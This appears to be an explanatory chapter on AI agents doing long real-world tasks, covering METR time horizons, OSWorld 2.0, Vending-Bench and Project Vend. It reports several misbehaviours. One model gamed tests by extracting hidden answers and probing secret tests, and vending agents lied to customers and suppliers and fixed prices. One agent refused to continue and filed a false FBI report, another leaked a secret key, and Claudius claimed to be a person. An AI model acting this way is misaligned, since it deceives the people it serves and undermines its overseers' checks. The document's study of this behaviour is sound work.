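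People can judge clarity, novelty and correctness, but slowly. In the second round of First Proof, a test with unpublished research problems, thirty referees assessed 39 prose submissions, with two or three referees per submission. AlphaProof trained on millions of problems, too many for any group of referees to mark. A developer could use a language model as the judge instead, but a system trained on its verdicts might learn to produce proofs that merely look convincing. The same difficulty arises with a goal such as "write a fair contract" or "make this street safer", where a program can check a few necessary conditions but not the outcome itself. AlphaProof could train on its own because false proofs received no reward, but nobody has an equally reliable way to reject a bad contract.

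## Long tasks on real computers

Most work on a computer has no test as exact as Lean's proof checker, and the person who wants it done usually describes it in a few sentences. Language-model agents can now do a good deal of this work. By one estimate, the best agents of early 2026 succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a human expert two working days. They did much worse on office work that involved several applications, and when given open-ended research questions, they wrote papers that expert reviewers rejected. Some agents also earned high scores by breaking the rules of the test.

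### The loop of a language-model agent

Like the agents that played ARC-AGI-3, an agent of this kind consists of a language model and a harness. XLANG Lab and collaborators (2026), in *OSWorld 2.0*, give an example in which someone wants to claim back the cost of a business trip. The agent works in a loop:

1. The model reads the request and looks at a picture of the current screen.
2. It proposes some steps, such as reading the firm's guide to expense claims, collecting the receipts and filling in the form.
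3. It chooses an action, for instance a click or a typed command, and the harness carries it out.
4. The harness returns the new screen or the command's output, and the model inspects it.
5. The model revises the remaining steps if necessary and goes back to step 3.

The agent could not complete this claim just by following a plan made at the start. The form requires personal details missing from the request, so the agent has to find them in an earlier claim. While it works, an email arrives that changes what it should do. The evidence also contains an inconsistency that only the user can clear up.

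The loop needs no separate world model or search program, though the model's written reasoning may serve as both. For example, the model might predict that the form will reject a claim without a receipt.

People give the agent tools and a final goal stated in words, and the agent finds the subgoals. Its only preparation for the particular task is usually the text it was trained on.

### Difficulty measured in human time

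METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert needs to complete it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's best-known statistic, the *50% time horizon*, the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. It is unrelated to a robot arm's planning horizon, and it doesn't measure how long an agent works, since agents usually finish several times faster than people.

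METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives each agent six attempts at every task and fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve has the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / H)ᵇ)

where t is the human time, p(t) is the agent's chance of success, H is the 50% time horizon, and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

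On METR's original tasks, GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent success and 25 minutes at 80 per cent, according to *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum posts (tdo, 2025). With b set to about 0.8, the curve fits both points and gives an estimated success rate for tasks of any other length.

| Time a human expert needs | Estimated chance that GPT-5 succeeds |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% |
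| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

A 50 per cent chance of success can be an average over tasks that a system reliably completes and tasks that it reliably fails. GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In January, METR (2026) recalculated the horizons of 14 models with a larger set of tasks, which raised GPT-5's to 214 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, reached about 12 hours, and Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours.

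### Limits of the longest horizons

The figure for Mythos Preview is a lower bound because METR had too few hard tasks. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take people that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, and METR calls estimates above 16 hours unreliable. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is also imprecise. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives its confidence interval as 5 to 66 hours, so the jump from earlier models may not reflect faster progress.

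Most people who delegate work want better than even odds of success. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts Mythos Preview's time horizon at about 4 hours for an 80 per cent success rate.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 models and found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to get from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases in human time.

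The human times come from people who were new to the task. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours, and someone who already knew the project would probably be faster.

METR also chose self-contained tasks that a program can score. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list of other differences from real work. For example, the tasks involve no other agents to cooperate or compete with, and a mistake has serious consequences in only a few of them. The agents do complete difficult programming tasks, so Witkin goes too far when he concludes that the benchmark shows almost nothing of substance. However, a horizon of 12 hours on these tasks does not imply 12 hours on any other kind of work.

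METR has since turned to harder and less tidy tasks. Its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026) relied on five difficult ones, including a contest to train a small language model quickly. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the time horizons with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that progress remained exponential for some capabilities, but that the models were weaker at judgement than at coding.

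### Office work from a screen

The expense claim is one of 108 tasks in OSWorld 2.0, which uses ordinary desktop programs and 31 imitation websites. The agent receives screenshots. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours.

At the end of each task, a program compares the state of the computer with a list of checkpoints, 27 on average. The full-completion score counts only finished tasks, while the partial-credit score also counts checkpoints the agent met in unfinished ones. In the June 2026 paper, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best results, with 20.6 per cent full completion and 54.8 per cent partial credit, at a cost of about $72 per task. It must have earned about 43 per cent of the available credit on the tasks it did not finish. This is real progress, but a partly finished task may be no use to the person who asked for it, for example if an expense claim has the wrong amount.

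The median task here is far shorter than the 12-hour, 50 per cent time horizon METR estimated for the older Opus 4.6. But GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed only 20 to 24 per cent of tasks shorter than 45 minutes, and none longer than 163 minutes.

The models in the study lost track of constraints, missed messages that arrived while they were working, guessed when they should have asked the user, and submitted work without checking it. They seldom failed because they could not click the right button or write code. They spent less than 7 per cent of their effort on recovering from and repairing mistakes, and were better at acting than at inspecting and revising their work.

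In September 2026, OpenAI reported OSWorld 2.0 scores of 72.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and 65.7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* lists 70.2 per cent for Claude Opus 5. These are almost certainly partial-credit scores, so comparing them with 20.6 per cent would overstate the progress. GPT-5.5 scored 13.0 per cent for full completion and 49.5 per cent with partial credit, and its successor's 65.7 per cent is a much more plausible improvement on the second figure.

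Astra's partial score of 72.6 per cent should therefore be compared with the 54.8 per cent of Opus 4.8, and it is still a clear improvement. But a partial score does not show how many tasks Astra finished. It could have finished nearly three quarters of them and earned nothing on the rest, or earned most of the credit on every task without finishing any. The harness can also affect the score. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes an agent that worked on the same tasks with a command line as well as the screen, which makes some of them a different kind of problem.

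### Goals met by unintended methods

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, but the result depended on how METR treated cheating. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

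| How METR counts cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR does not consider any of these numbers robust. The test contains few long tasks, and excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative ones, so a few decisions can change the estimate a lot. The highest figure measures how well the model can get a passing score by any means. The lowest comes closest to what the model can do by permitted means, but it may still be too low, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it properly.

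An agent can satisfy a scorer without doing what the user meant, because the scorer checks only the conditions its author wrote down. *OSWorld 2.0* gives the example of a user who asks for the shortest walking route and a scorer that checks only whether the route passes through certain points. An agent that submitted a driving route through those points would get full credit. The benchmark's designers looked for such loopholes by hand and had coding agents write tests to expose them.

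Sometimes an agent gets the correct result by the wrong method. For example, it might copy the expected answer when the person who set the task wanted to know whether it could work the answer out.

A classical planner can exploit gaps in its instructions too, as with the overloaded truck, but it can use only the actions that someone listed. An agent on a real computer can write a new program or open any file it can access, so nobody can list all its methods in advance. It may also be able to read or alter the scorer. A written prohibition covers only the methods its author thought of, and the agent may not obey it.

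An agent can cause harm even when its scorer has no loophole. XLANG Lab and its collaborators describe an agent that uploaded a software project as instructed but published a secret access key along with it. Another agent found that the computer had only about 398 MB of free disk space, then downloaded 372 MB of audio and left no space. A person would probably assume, without being told, that such things are unwelcome.

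The consequences can reach people outside a test, as in the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that work on safety grew faster after the incident.

Cheating need not come from a terminal goal. METR thinks the prompt and the exact wording of a task influence how often a model cheats. Training may also contribute if developers reward a model for passing automatic tests that have loopholes.

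The problem continued after GPT-5.6 Sol. In November, Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* described GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at pursuing what an AI grader would rate highly but poor at working out what the user wanted. This is a reviewer's impression, not a measurement, though Mowshowitz reports that most other feedback on the model was also negative.

### Two research questions without an automatic score

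In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect that a table of data differs from what a model expects. Each agent had six days, web access, $3,000 for language model use, and a separate budget for graphics processors. Because no program can tell whether open-ended research is good, an author of each original paper graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

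The two papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. The reviewers objected to poorly chosen data, conclusions that did not follow from the evidence, and writing that was very hard to understand.

The agents did the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashed machines and needed human help with only one software bug. Eleven of the researchers' colleagues had answered a question about this beforehand, and nine of them expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. The agents' first hypotheses also resembled those of the original authors.

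The agents abandoned their most ambitious ideas after quick early tests on small or artificial datasets gave disappointing results, and neither fundamentally changed its approach after the first ten hours. One had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their language-model budget unspent, although the instructions encouraged them to use it.

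A second copy of the model reviewed each of the agents' drafts and never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. It found many of the faults that the human reviewers later named, but mixed them with minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed to run better experiments. A checker such as VAL is easier to learn from because it identifies the action that failed, whereas an agent told that its dataset is badly chosen must work out most of the remedy itself. It is also unclear how good the AI reviewer was, since it never had a good paper to judge.

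Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking of the kind METR saw. If anything, the agents gave up attractive claims too readily.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. But when the team repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, nearly all the same failures appeared. The study is good evidence that these models could not complete these projects, but weaker evidence about research in general or later models.

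### Success rates on less tidy work

Other results from 2026 show lower success where people have to judge the work. For its November update, METR had models design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

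The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real, paid freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and web applications, and human judges compare the results with a professional's. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional in 15.8 per cent of projects, compared with 2.5 per cent for the best agent at the benchmark's release.

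An open-ended problem can be hard even when results are scored precisely. METR had six models look for ways to speed up the training of a small language model, with up to $10,000 to spend per run. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the two best, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, achieved speedups of about 1 and 1.5 per cent. METR estimates, with a great deal of uncertainty, that people spend about $2,500 for each 1 per cent of speedup. Much of that money goes into ideas that fail, so people too have to try and discard many ideas.

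OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026, the share of its researchers' tasks that agents completed alone rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. It also estimates that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that appears complete can contain errors that take people considerable effort to correct.

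Naam estimates from such data that agents reach 80 per cent success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. His figure for OpenAI includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Both are far below the 4 hours estimated for Mythos Preview on METR's tasks. Part of the gap comes from whose working time is measured, because an expert who knows a project may work up to ten times as fast as METR's newcomers. A tenfold difference would reduce 4 hours to 24 minutes, which could account for most of this gap. Naam argues that a large gap remains for the newest models, but its size is uncertain because he had to extrapolate their benchmark horizons from other test scores.

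## Running a shop for profit

An agent told to make money never finishes its task the way an agent told to file an expense claim does, because a shop could always earn more. Since 2025, Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that evaluates AI systems, has given language models this goal in a simulated vending business and in real shops. In the simulation, the best models now end a simulated year with more than twenty times their starting money. Most of the real shops have lost money, although a group of office vending machines largely stopped losing money after their operators changed the models, tools and procedures.

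### A goal with no final test

A program can measure a bank balance as exactly as Lean checks a proof, but no particular balance completes the goal. People therefore set a period, such as a year, and compare balances at the end. The agent has to find its own subgoals, such as choosing a supplier, filling the machine and setting prices.

An agent running a shop has to learn from slow and noisy feedback. Suppose the shop buys a drink for $1 and sells ten a day at $2, for a daily profit of $10. The agent raises the price to $2.40. If sales fall to eight a day, profit rises to 8 × $1.40 = $11.20, but if they fall to seven, it drops to $9.80. The agent must tell an average of seven sales a day from an average of eight while the weather and the day of the week also change demand, so it may need weeks to judge one price for one product.

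Other people respond to what the agent does, too. A customer who gets one discount may ask for another, and a supplier may charge more if the buyer seems desperate. AlphaZero also faced an opponent, but the rules of its games were fixed and it could practice over millions of them, whereas a shopkeeper can't go back and run the same year again with a different strategy.

### The simulated vending machine

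*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave each agent $500 and a vending machine with twelve slots, and charged the agent a $2 daily fee. The agent was a language model that used tools in the usual loop to search the web, email suppliers, check its stock and balance, and keep notes. A second agent stood in for the people who would fill the machine, collect the cash and change the prices. A language model wrote the suppliers' replies from data about real wholesalers. A formula set each day's sales from the price, weekday, season, weather and choice of products, with some random variation.

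A run lasted up to 2,000 messages and ended early if the agent could not pay the fee for ten days in a row. Most runs used about 25 million tokens and took five to ten hours. The score was net worth, which included unsold stock at its wholesale price. The table shows some of the results, from five runs per model and one run by a person who had never seen the task.

| Player | Average net worth | Worst run | Average units sold | Fewest units sold |
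|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 | 0 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 | 0 |
| Human | $844 | $844 | 344 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 473 | 65 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 | 108 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results varied widely around its average. It increased its net worth in three of its five runs and sold nothing in another. The person did better than the worst run of every model, but there was only one human run, so we don't know how much people's results vary.

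Much of Sonnet's lead also came from unsold stock. Only one of the ten runs by Sonnet and o3-mini ended with more than $500 in cash. In Sonnet's most valuable run, the agent kept ordering new products when it could have refilled the machine from its own storage. But it tracked daily sales carefully and identified higher weekend sales, a pattern the human player missed.

### Deliveries that had not arrived

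Failed runs often began when the agent mistook an expected delivery for a completed one. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and on that morning the agent tried to fill the machine, although the goods might arrive later in the day. When the instruction failed, the agent only had to wait and check again, but it usually tried to solve a problem that did not exist.

In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed after failing to stock the machine. When the $2 fee continued, it reported the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime and refused to go on. Claude 3.5 Haiku threatened legal action against a supplier that had in fact delivered. One o3-mini run stopped using the correct format for its tools and spent about 1,300 messages without completing any action. Models rarely recovered, though Gemini 2.0 Flash did in one run after it reread a delivery email and noticed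 that the date was later than its attempt to fill the machine.

The vending agents had a tool for checking their stock but often relied on what they expected to find. Step-by-step checks like those PLANEX made for STRIPS's robot would have caught this kind of error.

Forgetting does not appear to explain why the agents stopped selling. Each agent saw only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, so Backlund and Petersson compared the day this memory filled up with the day sales stopped. Across nine models, the correlation between the two dates was only 0.167. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's memory filled on day 51 and its sales stopped on day 102. Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped selling on day 8, before its memory filled on day 32. In a separate test with GPT-4o mini, agents with a larger memory did worse.

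The failures therefore did not coincide with the moment the models' memory filled. Forgetting may still have contributed, because seven of the nine models stopped selling after their memory had filled and older messages had begun to drop out. But forgetting poorly explains the delivery mistake, which involved an email only a few days old.

### A full year and higher scores

Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs' successor to the original benchmark, simulates a full year. It adds dishonest suppliers, late or failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The score is now the money in the bank at the end of the year, averaged over five runs, so unsold stock no longer counts. TechFeed reports that a run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and 60 to 100 million tokens.

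Claude Opus 4.6 raised the record from Gemini 3 Pro's $5,478 to $8,018 in February 2026, as *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* reports. In July, Claude Opus 5 reached $11,182, which TechFeed lists as the top score at the time. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, though this figure is not the result of a person who played the year. Opus 5 earned roughly 18 per cent of that estimate.

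Newer models have not always earned more. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse than earlier Opus and Sonnet models.

### Profit by questionable methods

The agents are scored only on money, so a lie that nobody penalises does not lower their score. The instructions also told them to do whatever it takes, according to Radio Royal. Andon Labs examined Opus 4.6's runs and found that the model had falsely told a customer it had processed a refund and had deceived suppliers about its purchase history. In the Arena, a version in which several agents compete, each with one machine, Opus 4.6 arranged with its rivals to fix prices, and bottled water rose to $3. It also raised its Kit Kat price by 75 per cent when a rival ran short, which was hard-nosed but not deceptive.

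Later models behaved similarly. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competitor had quoted less. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 invented supplier bids, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. TechRepublic attributes the record of $11,182 to the competitive version, but TechFeed attributes it to the single-agent test. In the July Arena round, Opus 5 came second with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400.

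It is unclear how much these methods contribute to profit. Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but less often than its predecessors, and Andon Labs found no other deceptive or power-seeking behaviour. It also earned less. Its greater honesty may have reduced its earnings, but its poor handling of adversarial agents could have done so on its own. According to Distill Intelligence, Fable 5 returned to deception and still underperformed.

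### Project Vend, phase one

In spring 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, decided what to stock, set the prices and talked to customers over the messaging service Slack. Anthropic's *Project Vend* explains that Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves and, without the agent's knowledge, also played the wholesaler.

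Claudius found suppliers for unusual requests and refused to provide harmful items, but it lost money. Its largest loss came from metal cubes that it sold for less than it had paid, because it quoted prices without looking up the cost. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink available online for $15, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

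Customers also talked Claudius into giving discounts and free goods. One employee pointed out that a 25 per cent discount for Anthropic staff made little sense when they were 99 per cent of the customers. Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but offered them again within days. Around 1 April, it claimed to be a person and said it would deliver products while wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic could not fully explain why.

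### Project Vend, phase two

Anthropic and Andon Labs then changed many things at once. The table follows their December account, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025).

| | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.0, later 4.5 |
| Agents | one shopkeeper | shopkeeper, "CEO" and merchandise designer |
| Tools | web search, notes, messages, price changes | also a web browser, customer records, purchase costs, payment links and reminders |
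| Procedure for new requests | none required | check price and delivery time before quoting |
| Locations | San Francisco | San Francisco, New York and London |
| Result | lost money | weeks with a loss became rare |

Anthropic considers the required checks one of the most effective changes. They led to higher prices and longer delivery estimates, both of which were more realistic. The merchandise agent also helped, because many of its products sold at a profit and it let the shopkeeper concentrate on food and drink.

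The CEO agent was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent after it was added, but it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. It ran on the same underlying model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same weaknesses.

The agents remained easy to persuade. They were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such deals. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire an employee as a security guard at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. It also accepted an unsupported claim about a vote and announced that an employee had become the real chief executive.

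Reporters at the Wall Street Journal put a similar system under more pressure in their newsroom. It started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin, according to Futurism. The better results in Anthropic's offices may therefore be partly due to friendlier customers. Anthropic notes that its employees had begun to tire of pressing for deals.

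### A boutique and a café in 2026

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a boutique in San Francisco selling books, candles and games. The company put Luna, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, in charge of $100,000 and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the products and hired the staff. People signed the lease and helped with permits, and Andon Labs formally employed the workers and guaranteed their pay, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026).

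Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that the shop was down $62,000 after about four months. Rent of $7,500 a month would account for $30,000 of that, and the founders had not expected the shop to be lucrative. Even so, many of Luna's errors were basic. Luna scheduled nobody for the opening weekend and had to find someone at the last minute. Resident's *When AI Runs a Store and Reality Rewrites the Rules* (2026) reports that it repeatedly ordered too many candles. It also approved every request for time off, even when this left the shop without staff and forced it to close.

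In August, Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of an attendance policy it had written and forgotten (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*).

Andon Labs also gave an agent called Mona a café to run in Stockholm. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) gave an optimistic account two weeks after the opening, and Distill Intelligence lists sales of 44,000 Swedish kronor. However, ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* reports that the café lost $6,000 under a Gemini model before Andon Labs switched to a GPT model.

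### From the simulation to real customers

Agents found suppliers, monitored stock and reordered products in both settings, and newer models with better tools did these things more reliably. The problem with tracking orders also occurred in both. An agent called Vendo received dozens of requests at once before a conference, lost track of several and recorded items as bought when they were not. Fortune (2026) reports that it ordered everything the night before and the goods arrived just in time.

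The AI shopkeepers gave in to persuasion only when dealing with real people. In the original Vending-Bench, a formula determined sales, so customers could buy less when prices rose but could not plead for a discount. In the later simulation, Opus 4.6 withheld a refund, while Claudius and Luna, which served real customers, were far too generous. But Opus 4.6 was a different model and had been told to do whatever it takes, so real customers may not be the only reason for the difference. Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful made its shopkeeper behave more like a friend than a trader.

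None of the shops had a control group, such as an identical shop with a human manager, and nobody could run the same months again. Project Vend's results improved after it got a new model, new tools and new procedures, but there is no way to tell how much each contributed. People were also involved throughout. Claudius had to check with a person before every purchase, and Anthropic's staff stepped in when customers tricked it. The shops are good evidence of what can go wrong, but not of how often an unsupervised agent would make a profit.

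A simulation can be repeated, but its final balance does not show which decisions earned or lost money. *AutoVend* (2026) also measures how well agents handle individual parts of a vending business and how their performance changes over time. ZenML notes that models may also recognise that they are in a simulation and behave differently. To address this, Andon Labs copies the state of a real business into a simulation, where it can run repeated tests. The tests start from realistic conditions, but what customers do after that point is simulated.

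## What planning from arbitrary real-world input would require

An AI shopkeeper receives its world as messages, stock lists and prices, so other people and programs have already turned most of the situation into text. A household robot would get camera images, sounds and the resistance of whatever its gripper touches. Suppose a parent tells it to "make the kitchen safe for a toddler". To do this in a home it has never seen, the robot would have to:

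1. judge from its sensors whether the kitchen is safe yet
2. infer what the sensors do not show, such as the contents of a closed cupboard
3. predict what its own actions and the child's will lead to, in a kitchen unlike those in its training data
4. find subgoals, because the job is too long to plan movement by movement
5. learn without causing the accidents it is meant to prevent

### Judging whether the kitchen is safe

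A STRIPS planner tests whether it has reached its goal by looking up a list of facts in its description of the current state. For the kitchen, someone must first define "safe" as a list of facts, such as that no knife is within the child's reach, and the robot must then judge from images whether each fact holds.

The list will probably be incomplete: it may cover every object on the floor but omit the chair that lets a child climb to the counter. A robot could also satisfy the list by locking the kitchen door, much as some computer agents met their scorers' conditions in ways nobody intended.

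Recognising the facts is difficult too. If a kitchen has ten dangerous objects within reach and the robot has a 95 per cent chance of detecting each one, independently of the others, it would miss at least one in about 40 per cent of such kitchens (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and still report that it had finished.

A goal photograph like the one V-JEPA 2-AC used would not help a robot much in making a kitchen safe for a child. Safe kitchens vary in appearance, and a photograph may not show whether a cupboard is latched. Safety also depends on what the child might do next, which the robot would have to predict.

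### Inferring what the sensors do not show

The usual mathematical framework for hidden facts is the *partially observable Markov decision process*. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) begins its account of generalist agents with this framework. The agent receives only an observation that depends on the state of the world, so it has to choose its actions based on its past observations and actions. Zidan, Pan and colleagues describe in *World Models* (2026) how a learned model can compress this history into an estimate of the current state.

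An ideal agent would keep a *belief*, a probability for every state the world might be in. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a cupboard's latch is closed. It tugs the door, which holds. A closed latch holds in 95 per cent of tugs, but an unlatched door sticks in 20 per cent. The new probability that the latch is closed is

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.20) ≈ 83%

If the door also stays shut on a second tug, the probability that it is locked rises to 96 per cent, provided the two results are independent. If damp wood makes the door stick every time, the second tug adds almost no information.

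Tugging the door does not make the kitchen safer, so a planner that scores actions only by progress toward the goal would never do it. The planner also has to score actions by the information they provide.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, gives an example of how hidden facts can trap an agent. Two places look identical, but moving forward requires a different action in each. An agent that always responds to the same view in the same way never gets through, while one that chooses at random eventually does. An agent with a memory could do better. Cifuentes also points out that an agent can reach a goal without knowing it, because the goal depends on the true state and the agent has only its observations.

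### How hard planning is in the worst case

Planning can be extremely hard even without hidden facts. In *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, Bylander (1994) studied a simple version in which a situation is a finite list of true-or-false facts, the planner knows them all at the start, and every action has exactly one outcome. Bylander proved that deciding whether any plan reaches the goal is *PSPACE-complete*. This means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only as a power of the problem's size, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method solves all such problems, though nobody has proved it.

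The proof has two parts. The first shows that limited memory is enough. With n facts there are 2ⁿ states, and the shortest plan never visits a state twice, so it has fewer than 2ⁿ actions. A program can check whether such a plan exists without writing it down. To find out whether state A leads to state B within 1,000 actions, it tries every state as a halfway point and checks each half the same way, with a limit of 500 actions. Each halving adds little to the memory needed, but the running time becomes enormous.

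The second part shows that planning is as hard as any other problem in PSPACE. Bylander translated every computation with limited memory into a planning task, using three actions for each kind of step the computer can take. A fast method for all planning tasks would therefore solve every problem in the class quickly.

The result holds even if every action has at most two positive preconditions and two effects. Planning becomes easy when actions have no preconditions, or when they have only positive preconditions and never delete a fact. FF can compute its estimate quickly because the estimate ignores deletions, which reduces the problem to this last case.

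Hidden facts make planning harder because the planner has to reason about the set of states the world might be in. Five true-or-false facts give 32 states but about 4.3 billion non-empty sets of states. If the planner starts with incomplete information and can observe nothing while the plan runs, deciding whether some plan is certain to work is EXPSPACE-complete. EXPSPACE allows exponentially more memory than PSPACE and provably contains harder problems.

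These results leave open whether a computer could childproof a kitchen. A worst-case result means that no fast method can solve every task in an infinite family, but it does not establish how common the hard tasks are. Bylander reports that in a separate analysis, most tasks could be solved efficiently under certain assumptions about their distribution. Ordinary tasks also have a structure that makes planning easier. Moving the bleach does not uncover the sockets, so a robot can largely deal with one hazard at a time. And a parent does not need the shortest plan, or a guarantee that the robot would succeed in every conceivable kitchen. The results do rule out a planner that is both fast and certain to solve every task, unless most computer scientists are wrong about PSPACE.

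### Predicting in an unfamiliar kitchen

A learned world model is most accurate for situations like those in its training data. Most recordings of kitchens show adults, who open drawers to take things out. A toddler may open drawers and climb them like stairs, and a model trained on few examples of this may predict that the child will stay on the floor.

A model can also learn patterns that hold only in the homes it was trained on. If parents in those homes had put latches on every cupboard with something dangerous inside, the model could learn that cupboards without latches are harmless. In a kitchen with no latches, it could then treat a cupboard with something dangerous inside as safe.

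Errors also build up when the model's prediction for one step becomes the starting point for the next. Zidan and colleagues list this among the field's persistent challenges, along with the transfer from simulation to reality. Suppose a robot predicts the path of a rolling cup, and each step increases the existing error by 20 per cent and adds another 1 mm. The prediction is then off by 26 mm after 10 steps and by about 1.2 metres after 30. Errors matter less in some processes, such as the closing of a drawer, which stops at the same place even if the model predicted its speed wrongly.

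Taking a new camera image after each movement limits this growth, as it did for the robot arms. It does not help with decisions that depend on what could happen much later, such as a child working a latch loose.

### Errors over a hundred steps

A robot's actions can fail even when its plan is sound. If it carries out each step correctly 99 per cent of the time, the steps are independent, and any error ruins the job, its chance of completing 100 steps is

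0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.366

or about 37 per cent. Correcting errors changes the result considerably.

| Share of errors the robot detects and corrects | Lasting errors per step | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1% | 37% |
| half | 0.5% | 61% |
| nine in ten | 0.1% | 90% |
| ninety-nine in a hundred | 0.01% | 99% |

A robot that corrects nine errors in ten does as well as one that makes a tenth as many errors and corrects none. A robot can therefore complete long tasks without near-perfect steps if it can detect its mistakes and has time to repair them. This works only for repairable mistakes, such as dropping a cup that the robot can pick up again, and not for ones it can't undo, such as a burn.

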